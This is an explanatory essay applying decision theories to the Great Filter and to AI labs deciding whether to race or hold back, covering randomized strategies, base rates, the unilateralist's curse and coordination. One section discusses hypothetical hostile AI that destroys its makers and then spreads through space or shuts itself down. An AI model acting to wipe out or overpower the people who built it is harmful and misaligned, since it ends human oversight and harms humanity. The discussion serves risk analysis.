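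FDT is less complete than its rivals. It needs an account of what would be true if a mathematical procedure gave a different answer from the one it gives, and of when two procedures are similar enough that if one gave a different answer, the other would too. Soares and Levinstein concede that nobody has a full theory of either.

They also discuss a variant by Ahmed in which travel is free and the agent can pay $1 for a coin whose toss even Death can't predict. She has a 50% chance of living if she lets the coin choose the city, and is certain to die otherwise. But on the standard CDT calculation, the coin is worth $499 and the better of staying and fleeing is always worth at least $500, so an agent who follows that calculation refuses the coin and dies.

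### The Great Filter

Astronomy gives some reason to fear that whatever our civilization does, most others like it have done the same and failed. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) argues that a civilization able to reach other stars would probably spread at close to the speed of light and visibly change what it reached, even if only a few of its members wanted to go. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such an expansion.

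At least one step on the way from lifeless matter to that outcome must therefore be very improbable. Hanson's list starts with a suitable star system, runs through self-reproducing molecules, simple and complex cells, sex, multicellular life and tool-using animals with big brains, and ends with our present stage and colonization. The Great Filter is whatever makes it so rare to get through the whole list.

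If the improbable step is behind us, we were lucky and may have a long future. If it is ahead, almost every civilization that reaches our stage later fails. Hanson thinks that finding traces of alien life would probably be bad news, because the easier it is for life to get as far as we have, the more of the filter must still be ahead.

Even a small remaining share of the Great Filter would be alarming. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) reasons that because we see no civilizations among more than 10^20 stars, the whole filter must cut a star's chance of producing a visible one by at least 20 powers of ten. If a tenth of that, or two powers of ten, is still ahead of us, our chance of spreading to the stars is below 1%.

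Hanson hoped that knowing this might help a civilization look after its ecosystems, be more careful with dangerous physics experiments, and build refuges where some people could survive a disaster.

### Shulman's argument

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks the warning would do much less than that. Shulman (2012), in *Future Filter Fatalism*, compares our position with that of the man in Damascus. His argument has four steps:

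1. Suppose that much of the Great Filter is ahead, so almost all civilizations like ours fail.
2. It follows that such civilizations almost never adopt a strategy that works.
3. We are such a civilization, so a strategy that we adopt is probably one that many of them adopted, or no better than theirs.
4. Our adopting a strategy is therefore strong evidence that it will fail.

We could expect a strategy to work only if it looked very good on its merits and we were "highly unusual" in adopting it or anything as good. A bizarre fluke that made the strategy possible for us might make us unusual enough, but knowing about the Great Filter would not, because any civilization with telescopes and some curiosity could work that out.

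The definition of conditional probability shows how unusual we would have to be. For any strategy S,

P(success | S) = P(success and S) / P(S) ≤ P(success) / P(S).

Suppose that one civilization in 1,000 succeeds and one in ten adopts S. Even if every successful civilization used S, it would work for only 1% of the civilizations that adopted it. For S to have a better than even chance, fewer than one civilization in 500 could adopt it, which would make it nearly as rare as success.

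The same inequality explains why Shulman adds "or any strategy as good." If one civilization in ten adopts S or something at least as effective, at most 1% of them succeed. S is the least effective strategy in that group, so it can't do better than the group's average.

A success rate of 1% would still be ten times the average of 0.1%. Shulman accepts that a strategy can improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail. His argument is therefore a reason to expect less of our best strategy, but it gives us no reason to switch to a worse one.

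It can still produce the instability of Death in Damascus. In an invented case with two plans, for example, choosing either one is evidence that many failed civilizations chose it too.

| | Chance that plan S would work | Chance that plan T would work |
|---|---|---|
| If we choose S | 3% | 20% |
| If we choose T | 30% | 2% |

EDT recommends S because choosing S gives a 3% chance of success and choosing T gives 2%. Under CDT, the two plans look equally good to an agent who is about 62% likely to choose S, with each seeming to have a 13% chance of working. If she becomes more likely than that to choose S, T looks better, and if she becomes less likely, S does. Once she settles on a plan, her estimate for it drops to 3% or 2% and the other plan looks more than six times as good, though her estimate for that plan would also have dropped if she had chosen it.

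### Cheap and obvious plans

Miller and Felton's *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management* (2017) works out which strategies other civilizations are most likely to have tried. All else being equal, these strategies have a low cost, few side effects and what appears to be a good chance of success. If civilizations tried them and failed anyway, we should be most suspicious of the plans that look best to us.

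They advise looking for strategies that depend on knowledge earlier civilizations couldn't have had. Perhaps a civilization like ours a billion years ago could not have detected dark energy, because the universe had not yet expanded enough. If so, we should put extra effort into finding a strategy that uses such discoveries.

An attractive plan thus has two things to weigh against each other, its merits and the number of others who probably tried it. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a simple way to put a number on the failures. Start by treating every success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging p over all the possible rates, weighted by how well each one predicts the failures, gives

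∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2).

Suppose 100 civilizations have failed and none has succeeded.

| Civilizations that tried the plan | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

A plan that half of the civilizations tried has about a 2% chance of working, and a plan that only one tried has a one-in-three chance.

The figures depend on three assumptions. One is the uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. It gives an untried plan a 50% chance of success, which is far too generous when 100 civilizations have failed at the same task. A planner might instead use a prior with an average of 1%, under which the estimate after n failures is 1 / (n + 100). An untried plan then gets 1%, and one that failed 50 times gets 0.67%. The untried plan is now only 1.5 times as promising as the other, compared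 with 26 times under the uniform prior. The advantage of an untried plan therefore depends heavily on how likely we thought new plans were to succeed in the first place.

The rule also treats the tries as independent. If a plan has a flaw that dooms everyone who uses it, one failure is enough to rule it out and the next 49 add no information. Finally, the rule gives every civilization the same odds. If the 50 that tried the plan were less careful than we are, their failures are weaker evidence about our chances.

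Nobody has counted the failed civilizations or recorded what they tried, so any n we put into the formula is a guess about how many there were and how much they thought like us.

Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest a different limit. If N civilizations have tried the N most effective strategies and failed, they expect the next one to have less than a 1/(N + 1) chance of working. With 100 civilizations, that is under 1%.

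The limit makes sense before we hear about any failures, if at most one strategy can work and the list begins with the likeliest. But each failure should raise our estimate for the strategies that remain. If we knew that exactly one of 101 equally promising strategies worked, and 100 had failed, the last would be certain to work. If we had initially thought there was an even chance that none of them worked, its chance would be only 1 in 102. Turchin and Yampolskiy's low figure is therefore reasonable for someone who seriously doubts that the problem has a solution.

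### Choosing at random

Turchin and Yampolskiy think that for a civilization, being typical has the same effect as Death's foresight, because others like us have probably reached any conclusion that we reach by good reasoning. Their proposed escape, like Ahmed's coin, is to leave some decisions to chance. Humanity might use a quantum random number generator to choose, for example, whether to give up nanotechnology or synthetic biology, or whether to develop quickly or slowly.

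They recommend about seven binary choices for 100 failed civilizations, because seven coin tosses have 128 possible outcomes. They put the chance of survival at 1% at best, arguing that if it were much higher, we would see survivors. If 100 civilizations had each had a one in ten chance, all of them would have failed only about once in 38,000 cases. With a 1 in 128 chance each, all 100 would fail 46% of the time, so seeing no survivors would be unsurprising.

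They also notice that randomizing could backfire. If every civilization chose at random, most would perish because random strategies are mostly bad. To avoid this, they suggest first tossing a coin to decide whether to randomize or follow the plan that looks best. They call the idea a last resort for when other plans have failed or are already in place, and it would require more global coordination than exists.

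The proposal to randomize is reasonable only if careful planning has less than about a 1% chance of working. Randomizing makes us less like the civilizations that failed, but it also ignores everything we know about which plans are good.

Vladimir Slepnev objected with the example of an exam whose only question is which fruit the examiner is thinking of. A student who knows that someone equally clever has already failed should assume the first student probably said "apple" and give a different answer. If N students have failed, the next should skip the N most likely answers. In the comments on *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, the blog post that came before the paper, he went further, arguing that randomizing never helps because some single answer always has the highest expected value.

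He then realized that he was wrong about students who don't know their place in line. Suppose that there are two students who reason alike, and that the second takes the exam only if the first fails. The examiner is thinking of an apple with probability 0.6 and a banana with probability 0.4. If both students say "apple," there is a 60% chance that one of them passes. If each says "apple" with probability x, the chance is

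0.6 × [1 − (1 − x)²] + 0.4 × (1 − x²) = 0.4 + 1.2x − x²,

which is highest at x = 0.6, where it reaches 76%. Slepnev's correction relies on updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before she learned anything about her situation.

If the students knew their places in the order, they could do even better. The first would say "apple" and the second "banana," and with only two fruits to choose from, one would be sure to pass. Randomizing is therefore a substitute for knowing what others have tried. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that civilizations could use the age of the universe as a rough place number, which would reduce their need to randomize.

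Paul Almond proposed a policy that relies on our similarity to other civilizations instead of trying to escape it. We could commit ourselves to staying invisible to them. If civilizations that think like us do the same, the sky is quiet because they are hiding, and they may all be alive. Under EDT, making this commitment would be good news. Under CDT, this is a strange reason to hide, because our decision can't change whether other civilizations survived.

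### Whether most civilizations fail after reaching our stage

Shulman's conclusion depends on much of the filter being ahead of us. The silence may instead have an early cause, such as the difficulty of getting life started.

Life on Earth got through the early steps at a fairly steady pace, but Hanson shows that this is poor evidence that they were easy. Suppose a burglar has one hour to pick five locks, which on average take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He almost never succeeds, but when he does, the last two locks take him about 0.24 hours each on average, though one is ten times as hard as the other. Anyone looking back on their own evolution is like a burglar who got through, and can't tell from the timing how lucky they were. Hanson finds about five roughly equal gaps between major changes in the fossil record, which is what a series of hard steps would produce. He warns that changes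 in the environment, such as the rise of oxygen, could explain some of the timing.

The silence may not be surprising. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* recommends putting the full range of scientific uncertainty into the calculation instead of single best guesses. If there is a 10% chance that the galaxy contains a million civilizations and a 90% chance that it contains only ours, the average is about 100,000. Someone who looks only at the average will be surprised by an empty sky, even though there was a 90% chance of one.

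In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) uses the self-indication assumption (SIA) to argue for a late filter. Under SIA, we should favor possible worlds in proportion to how many observers like us they contain. Suppose two worlds seem equally likely, one with a single civilization at our stage and one with 1,000 that nearly all fail later. SIA makes the second world 1,000 times as likely as the first. The argument depends on accepting SIA, and a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, gives different answers depending on which observers we include in the reference class.

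Human extinction is also not quite the same as a filter. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson points out that the Earth may remain habitable for another 1.5 billion years. A disaster that killed most animals and plants would probably leave complex cells and sexual reproduction intact, so intelligent life could well evolve again. Late disasters can explain why we see no alien civilizations only if they are permanent or keep recurring.

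Doubt about where the filter is makes Shulman's argument much weaker. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that most of it is ahead, in which case our plan has a 1% chance of working. If the filter is behind us, we judge the plan on its merits and give it 50%. The overall estimate is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 50 = 40.2%.

The argument has cost the plan about ten percentage points. That matters, but it is a long way from doom.

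### Why an empty sky says little about AI

The filter is an even worse guide to plans for making AI safe. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes a paper by the astronomer Michael Garrett, who thinks advanced AI might be the Great Filter and cut technological civilizations short. The main objection is that a hostile AI powerful enough to wipe out its makers would probably then colonize space.

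Hanson noted in passing that such an AI "should be visible," and Grace developed the point in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI took over and began reshaping the reachable universe, our star would have passed the whole filter, even if no humans survived. If anyone nearby had built such an AI long ago, it would probably have reached us. Oesterheld, in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, also thinks that uncontrolled AI explains the silence poorly, for the same reason.

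Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, concludes that the more reason we have to fear a late filter, the less we have to fear hostile AI, and vice versa. The surer we are that many civilizations reach our stage and then fail, the less likely it is that expanding AIs usually destroy them. If we are confident that civilizations like ours usually build such AIs, there can't have been many such civilizations, so the filter is mostly behind us. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, argues that convincing evidence for both dangers could be better news than convincing evidence for just one, because at most one can be real.

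One reply is that an AI might spread too fast for anyone to see it coming. In the discussion under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a commenter considers probes that travel at 99.9% of the speed of light. Even after crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light-years, they would arrive only about a century after the first light from their launch, so any civilization still able to look at the sky would almost always find it empty.

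Another commenter answered that if such expansion were common, early civilizations would have taken most planets, and few new civilizations would appear late. Ours seems to be late, since most Earth-like planets in the Milky Way are on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth, according to *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. Our existence on an untouched planet is therefore evidence against fast-spreading AIs being common.

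An AI could also destroy its makers and then shut itself down, or have goals it can satisfy without expanding into space. In either case, we would see no sign of it. But AI could be the Great Filter only if it ended this way almost every time, since a single exception could spread across the galaxy.

An empty sky suggests that few civilizations nearby have built an expanding AI of any kind. It doesn't show that AI is safe, because a friendly AI would probably expand too, or help its makers to do so. If other civilizations had built many powerful AIs, the sky should look busy whether 10% or 90% of those AIs were hostile, so we can't infer from an empty sky what share of such projects go wrong.

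Miller and Felton conclude, more boldly, that the silence should make us slightly more willing to attempt a self-improving AI, because a failed attempt might be visible. Since we see no such failures, perhaps few doomed civilizations tried it. This is a valid point about how often others have tried the plan, but an untried plan can still be terrible. They also give no weight to other life that a hostile AI might destroy as it spread.

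### From civilizations to labs

The inequality behind Shulman's argument holds for any group, including AI labs, but it is much less frightening when failure is less common. If 20% of comparable efforts succeed and 80% of them used a certain plan, that plan can't have worked more than 25% of the time. A plan that fewer than 40% used could have a better than even chance, so a lab would need a somewhat unusual plan, whereas a civilization facing a late filter would need an almost unique one.

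Miller and Felton's suspicion of cheap and obvious plans also applies to labs. Twelve AI companies have published similar safety policies, so a lab that adopts the standard policy can hardly assume it has found something others missed. But the policy's wide use doesn't mean it has repeatedly failed. No lab has yet carried a safety plan through to the end, so n, the number of failures in Laplace's rule, is zero for now. Even three failures would only lower the estimated chance of success to one in five.

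A lab also has far less reason than a civilization to treat its own choice as evidence of what others chose. Civilizations can't observe one another, so each has to guess from its own reasoning what the rest tried. A lab can read its rivals' policies and watch what they do, so its own decision adds little evidence about them. Like a student who knows her place in line and has seen the earlier answers, it can avoid repeating a failed one without tossing a coin.

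Civilizations many light-years apart can fail without affecting each other, so 50 or 100 failures could build up. But on one planet, the first lab to cause a large enough catastrophe may end every other lab's plan too. A surviving lab will never have a long list of such catastrophes to learn from, only smaller failures and near misses.

Investigators can find out what caused those smaller failures. After its security incident in July 2026, for example, OpenAI could identify a specific weakness, its reliance on isolated computing environments, and add monitoring to address it. But Turchin and Yampolskiy note that we can't learn what killed other civilizations, if anything did, until we have explored much of space, and their argument for randomizing depends on that ignorance.

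## When several labs face the same choice

People who build advanced AI despite fearing it often argue, much as Altman did in 2015, that others will build it anyway, so a careful company should get there first. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes the blogger Scott Alexander's related worry that criticism mostly discourages the most careful companies and "the reckless ones will get there first."

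The argument assumes that the other labs' behavior is fixed. If those labs accept the same argument, each races because it expects the others to, and that expectation comes true partly because they all acted on it.

### Two labs

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to race ahead or hold back while safety research catches up. The first lab cares only about whether advanced AI turns out safe, and it estimates the chance of that as follows.

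| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 60% | 20% |
| Lab races | 65% | 30% |

CDT recommends racing, which raises the chance of a safe outcome by 5 percentage points if the rival holds back and by 10 if the rival races. If the rival has a mirror-image table and also follows CDT, both race and the chance is 30%, half what it would have been if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

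Now suppose the rival is a near-copy of the lab, with similar staff, the same fears and the same way of reaching decisions. Neither can influence the other, but they will very probably reach the same conclusion. For exact copies, the only possible outcomes are 60% and 30%, so EDT recommends holding back.

Real rivals are less alike. Say the rival holds back with probability 0.5 if the lab does, and with probability q if the lab races. Then, in percent,

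V(hold back) = 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40

V(race) = q × 65 + (1 − q) × 30 = 30 + 35q

and EDT recommends holding back if q is below 10/35, or about 0.29. News that the lab is racing would have to lower the probability that the rival holds back by more than about 21 points. If the rival were 95% likely to hold back alongside the lab, a drop of 15 points would be enough. If it were only 25% likely to, even a drop to zero would just make the two options equal.

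The table deserves some suspicion. Both labs want AI to be safe, whereas the players in most prisoner's dilemmas want different things. The labs face a dilemma only because each thinks the world is safer with itself in front. If the lab races alone, it puts the chance of a safe outcome at 65% and its rival puts it at 20%, and they can't both be right. A lab that gave the two estimates equal weight would use 42.5% whenever only one of them races. Holding back would then be better whether the rival held back (60% against 42.5%) or raced (42.5% against 30%), so CDT would recommend it too.

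Racing is the better reply to a rival that holds back only if the lab puts at least 89% weight on its own estimate. A lab with a much better safety record than its rival might have grounds for that. But people generally overrate themselves relative to their peers, and the rival probably feels just as sure.

### How similar the labs would have to be

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried out a game of this kind on his friends and colleagues in 1983. Oesterheld uses a simplified version in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty players who can't communicate each choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each player earns $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone takes. Hofstadter thought rational players would realize that they would all reach the same answer, and would therefore cooperate, which he called superrationality.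 In his own experiment, 14 people defected and six cooperated, and some of the six cooperated for other reasons. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

EDT's recommendation depends heavily on the number of players. In Oesterheld's version, a player should give if her giving makes each of the other 19 at least 13 percentage points more likely to give, because 19 × $2 × 0.13 is about the $5 she gives up. With five players, which is closer to the number of leading labs, the threshold would be about 63 points.

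Knowing about the other players also weakens the correlation. Oesterheld imagines that a postal worker who is excellent at predicting people's answers tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she defects. The postal worker has told everyone much the same thing, so nearly everyone defects and the prediction comes true. A lab that watches its rivals closely is in a similar position. The forecast that "others will build it anyway" may be accurate partly because those other labs are acting on the same forecast.

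Oesterheld's solution is for players to commit to cooperating before they hear any prediction. This helps only if the others are likely to make the same commitment. He thinks superrationality rarely matters between people on Earth, who are few and usually have ordinary ways to influence one another.

There is some evidence that people reason like this without having heard of the theory. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% of the time when they knew the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, they defected only 63% of the time. Someone who considered only how her choice affected her own payoff would defect in all three cases. Perhaps players who didn't know the other's choice felt that their own was evidence of it. The standard explanation is that they were irrational,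 and Oesterheld himself doubts that such intuitions are strong in everyday life.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, suspects that correlations between people are weaker still. He turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, and a commenter cited this as an example of choosing a policy for everyone in a similar position. Dai answered that he had ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to signal approval of the company's plans or become biased in its favor. He expects that if someone worked out the mathematics of FDT for humans, the set of decision-makers correlated with a typical person would be tiny, little more than copies of that person in other possible universes. People differ in their risk tolerance, ethics and guesses about AI, all of which affect their decisions.

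Another commenter replied that similarity comes in degrees, so a continuous version of FDT should give partial similarity some weight. That is reasonable, and EDT already does this because q can take any value. But nobody has measured q for a pair of AI labs, and an error of ten points could easily reverse the recommendation.

Very weak correlations could still matter if there were enough decision-makers. This is the idea behind evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes it as cooperation between similar agents with different values in parts of a large universe that can't affect one another. In Oesterheld's illustration, if one person's cooperation makes each of a billion such agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more of them to do so. A lab has far fewer rivals than that,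 so a very weak correlation would matter much less to its choice.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that even the large-world version should guide humans or early AI systems. DiGiovanni sketches a model in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If this holds for labs, one lab's choice is decent evidence about what other worried labs will do, but poor evidence about the reckless rival whose restraint it most wants. Oesterheld accepts a related point, that someone acting purely for a certain reason is no evidence about what people who don't care about that reason will do.

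If labs left such decisions to AI, their choices could become much more strongly correlated. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that people hardly ever face a copy of themselves, but that copying is normal for software.

### Whether the rivals want to slow down

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks the dilemma is a poor description of the AI industry. In a July 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, he accepted the moral principle behind correlated choice. Littering is wrong, for instance, because the world would be better if everyone who thinks like you refrained. But he said that too many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and wouldn't slow down even if others did. He therefore sees very little correlation between his leaving the race and their leaving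 it. He thinks Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit more easily.

In the two-lab example, this means the rival is unlikely to hold back, whatever the lab does. If the chance that the rival holds back is 10%, the lab has a 24% chance of a safe outcome by holding back and at least 30% by racing, so EDT recommends racing too.

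Karnofsky granted that AI progress would slow if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, mainly because fewer people would be working on it. But he expects the slowdown to be slight, and he thinks the result would be worse overall. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the answer.

Critics reply that the most important rivals do say they are worried. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) names Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all of whom have called AI a huge risk to humanity. Grace asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four talked and decided they wanted one. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace doesn't see why the four couldn't approach him. A defender of Karnofsky could answer that people who wanted a joint slowdown would have been lobbying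 for one all along.

Five months later, on September 12, all four men publicly endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. calling for labs to pace development. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

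This is evidence against Karnofsky's description of the rivals, but only about what they say. Berkowitz notes that, with elections 51 days away, endorsing safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown, and that the labs had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's pause on releases in November partly met that dare, although a lab can keep improving models it doesn't release.

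Karnofsky's argument still applies to China. Berkowitz reports that nobody there was having a similar change of heart, and Amodei says American labs can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

### Nearly identical goals

Players who want almost the same thing can still end up with the worst result, so it would not be enough for every rival to care about safety. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with two AI agents that provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the whole service is only as good as the weaker part. An agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality. The agents split the bonus if they chose the same quality.

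| First agent's quality | Second agent's quality | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 9 and 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 and 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 and 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 and 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 2 |

If both agents choose 7, either gains by dropping to 6. The other then does best by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0, which is the only stable outcome. Economists call this game the Traveler's Dilemma. With more levels of quality, both agents will still choose 0 even when their goals are arbitrarily close to perfectly aligned.

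Labs could be in a similar position if the world is only as safe as its least careful lab, and a lab gains a little business by being slightly less careful than its rivals. In the game, dropping one level lowers quality by 1 and raises an agent's share of the bonus from 2 to 4, so the agent gains only because the bonus is more than twice the size of a step. If the rules allowed only 7 or 0, dropping from 7 to 0 would reduce an agent's payoff from 9 to 4, so two agents at 7 would stay there. A few widely spaced safety standards may therefore hold up better than a fine scale that lets each lab lower its standard slightly.

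People who play this game often choose numbers well above the minimum. The economist Kaushik Basu, who invented it, has suggested that altruism is the reason. It is unclear whether a company with shareholders would do the same.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even labs that have identical goals and nothing to gain from cutting corners can take too many risks, because they make different mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member acts for the common good and relies on its own estimate of whether the step is worthwhile.

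Suppose that five labs are each able to publish a powerful model's weights, and that doing so would in fact be harmful. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Even if each lab is right nine times out of ten, the most optimistic one decides for them all. If N labs each err independently with probability p, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with every lab that gains the ability to act. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't.

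One of several proposed remedies is for the labs to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. But this takes time, the labs often still disagree afterward, and in some cases the information itself is dangerous.

A lab could also set a higher threshold for acting by asking how good the step is likely to be if every other lab has considered it and declined. In one model of this choice, the true value of a step and each agent's error both have a standard deviation of 1. An agent on its own should act on any estimate above zero, but two agents should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. To set its threshold this way, a lab has to know roughly how many others could take the step and how reliable their judgment is. It also has to trust them to be equally cautious.

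The remaining approach is to let the group decide, for instance by majority vote, while members keep their own opinions. If the five labs vote, the harmful step goes ahead only if at least three are wrong, and the chance of that is below 1%. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because a single mistaken lab could block a good step, which would happen 41% of the time at the same error rate.

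Both figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic for such similar labs. If their errors matched perfectly, the harmful step would go ahead 10% of the time with or without a vote. Similar labs therefore suffer less from the curse but also gain less from voting.

Deciding who should vote is hard. A vote among those who have a dangerous ability leaves out people who never developed it because they think nobody should have it. This is a serious problem for AI, since anyone who considers advanced AI too dangerous to build is unlikely to be running a leading lab. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a member that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and suggest there is a case for excluding it.

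*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more fundamentally that the historical record doesn't support discouraging people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks, and that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse helped offset the excessive deference that past societies had for other reasons. The objection is strong for ideas and disclosures that society can later correct, but much weaker for a step that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because one bad maverick can then do more harm than many good ones do good.

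### Influence and agreements

A lab that holds back in public can change what its rivals do, which is a reason to hold back that causal decision theory also recognizes. One way to separate this influence from correlation is to imagine that the lab holds back in secret. Any evidence its choice still provides about what its rivals will do comes from correlation alone.

In the two-lab example, suppose the rival has a 50% chance of holding back if the lab does and a 25% chance if the lab races. EDT recommends holding back because the 25-point gap is more than the 21 points required. If the lab's influence accounts for only 15 of those points, CDT counts only those 15 and recommends racing. If it accounts for all 25, CDT also recommends holding back.

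The events of September 12 are better evidence of influence than of correlation. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all responded to Amodei's essay, so they didn't reach their positions independently. All four men also faced the same political pressure, which may have influenced them. A lab that hopes its rivals will follow its example again should therefore ask whether they would do so once the pressure eases.

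Examples spread most easily when following them requires little sacrifice. Karnofsky draws on a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded to get food companies to sell only cage-free eggs. A few protesters were often enough to win a pledge, and the pledges multiplied as more companies signed. He estimates adherence to the pledges at about 50%, maybe more. He thinks AI companies could likewise adopt many safety measures without losing the race, and that a leading lab can show others how. A long pause requires a large sacrifice, so this approach is less promising for the decision in the two-lab example.

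Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation that requires larger sacrifices. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Defecting first gains a player 1 now and loses 2 in each later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if each round matters to the players at least a third as much as the one before. Labs do interact repeatedly, over many models, but the threat of losing future cooperation does little to deter a lab that thinks the next model will decide the race, which is when holding back matters most.

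Conditional promises can fail because everyone waits for someone else. Two labs that each promise to stop once the other has stopped may both keep going. Computer programs that decide by simulating each other have the same problem, since neither simulation ever finishes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple program that solves this by cooperating unconditionally 1% of the time and otherwise copying whatever it predicts the other will do. Two such programs always end up cooperating. For labs, the equivalent is a small first step that doesn't depend on anyone else.

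Conitzer and Oesterheld compare a series of such steps to nuclear disarmament, in which each side gives up some of its options only after checking that the other has done so. Amodei's essay proposed a step that would make checking easier. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he wants leading labs to give outside evaluators offices, badges, company laptops and the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. If the evaluators could tell other labs what they saw, a lab considering holding back would no longer have to infer its rival's choice from its own.

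## When a plan is different enough to escape the base rate

A plan may have a feature that most earlier efforts lacked. How much that feature should change the forecast depends on how much more common it was among the earlier successes than among the failures.

### The odds calculation

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 5% chance of success is the same as odds of 1 to 19, or one success for every 19 failures. A feature's likelihood ratio is the share of successes that had it divided by the share of failures that had it. By Bayes' rule,

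odds given the feature = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio.

A plan that starts at odds of 1 to 19, a 5% chance, needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 to reach an even chance, and ordinary advantages fall far short of that. Suppose 80% of successful efforts and 40% of failed ones had an independent safety board. Having a board then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the plan's odds to 2 to 19, or about a 9.5% chance.

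Three features like this would multiply the odds by 8 and give a chance of 8/27, or about 30%, but only if they are independent among the successes and also among the failures. Such features often share a cause. A wealthy patron might fund a safety board and a large research budget, and also allow a generous deadline. Suppose that among efforts with a board, 90% of the successes and 80% of the failures also had the large budget. Learning about the budget then multiplies the odds by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If learning about the deadline multiplies them by the same factor, the three features raise the chance to about 12%.

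The features a plan lacks also affect its chance of success. In the same record, 20% of successes and 60% of failures had no safety board, so lacking one multiplies the odds by 1/3 and lowers the chance from 5% to 1.7%. A lab with two of three independent features, but not the third, should multiply its odds by 2 × 2 × 1/3. That gives 6.6%, barely above the base rate, while counting only the two features it has would give 17%.

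### Four tests

Nobody has counted these shares for AI labs, so a lab can't look up its ratio. It can still use the formula to see which features could have a high ratio.

An unusual feature helps a plan escape the base rate only if it addresses why earlier efforts failed. If they ran out of time, better security against theft would have saved few of them, so its ratio is probably close to 1, however unusual it is. A lab therefore needs to know why those efforts failed before it can say that its plan avoids the same failures.

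The feature also has to be rare among the failures. If f is the share of failures that had it, its ratio can't be higher than 1/f, even if every success had it. A feature that 40% of failures had can have a ratio of at most 2.5, and a ratio of 19 requires that no more than one failure in 19 had it. Rarity is easy to misjudge because the failures may have claimed the same advantage when they started. If 70% of successes and 10% of failures really had a careful culture, the ratio is 7, which raises a 5% chance of success to 27%. But an outsider usually has only a project's claim to go on, and if 95% of successes and 80% of failures claimed a careful culture, the claim has a ratio of 1.2, which raises 5% to about 6%.

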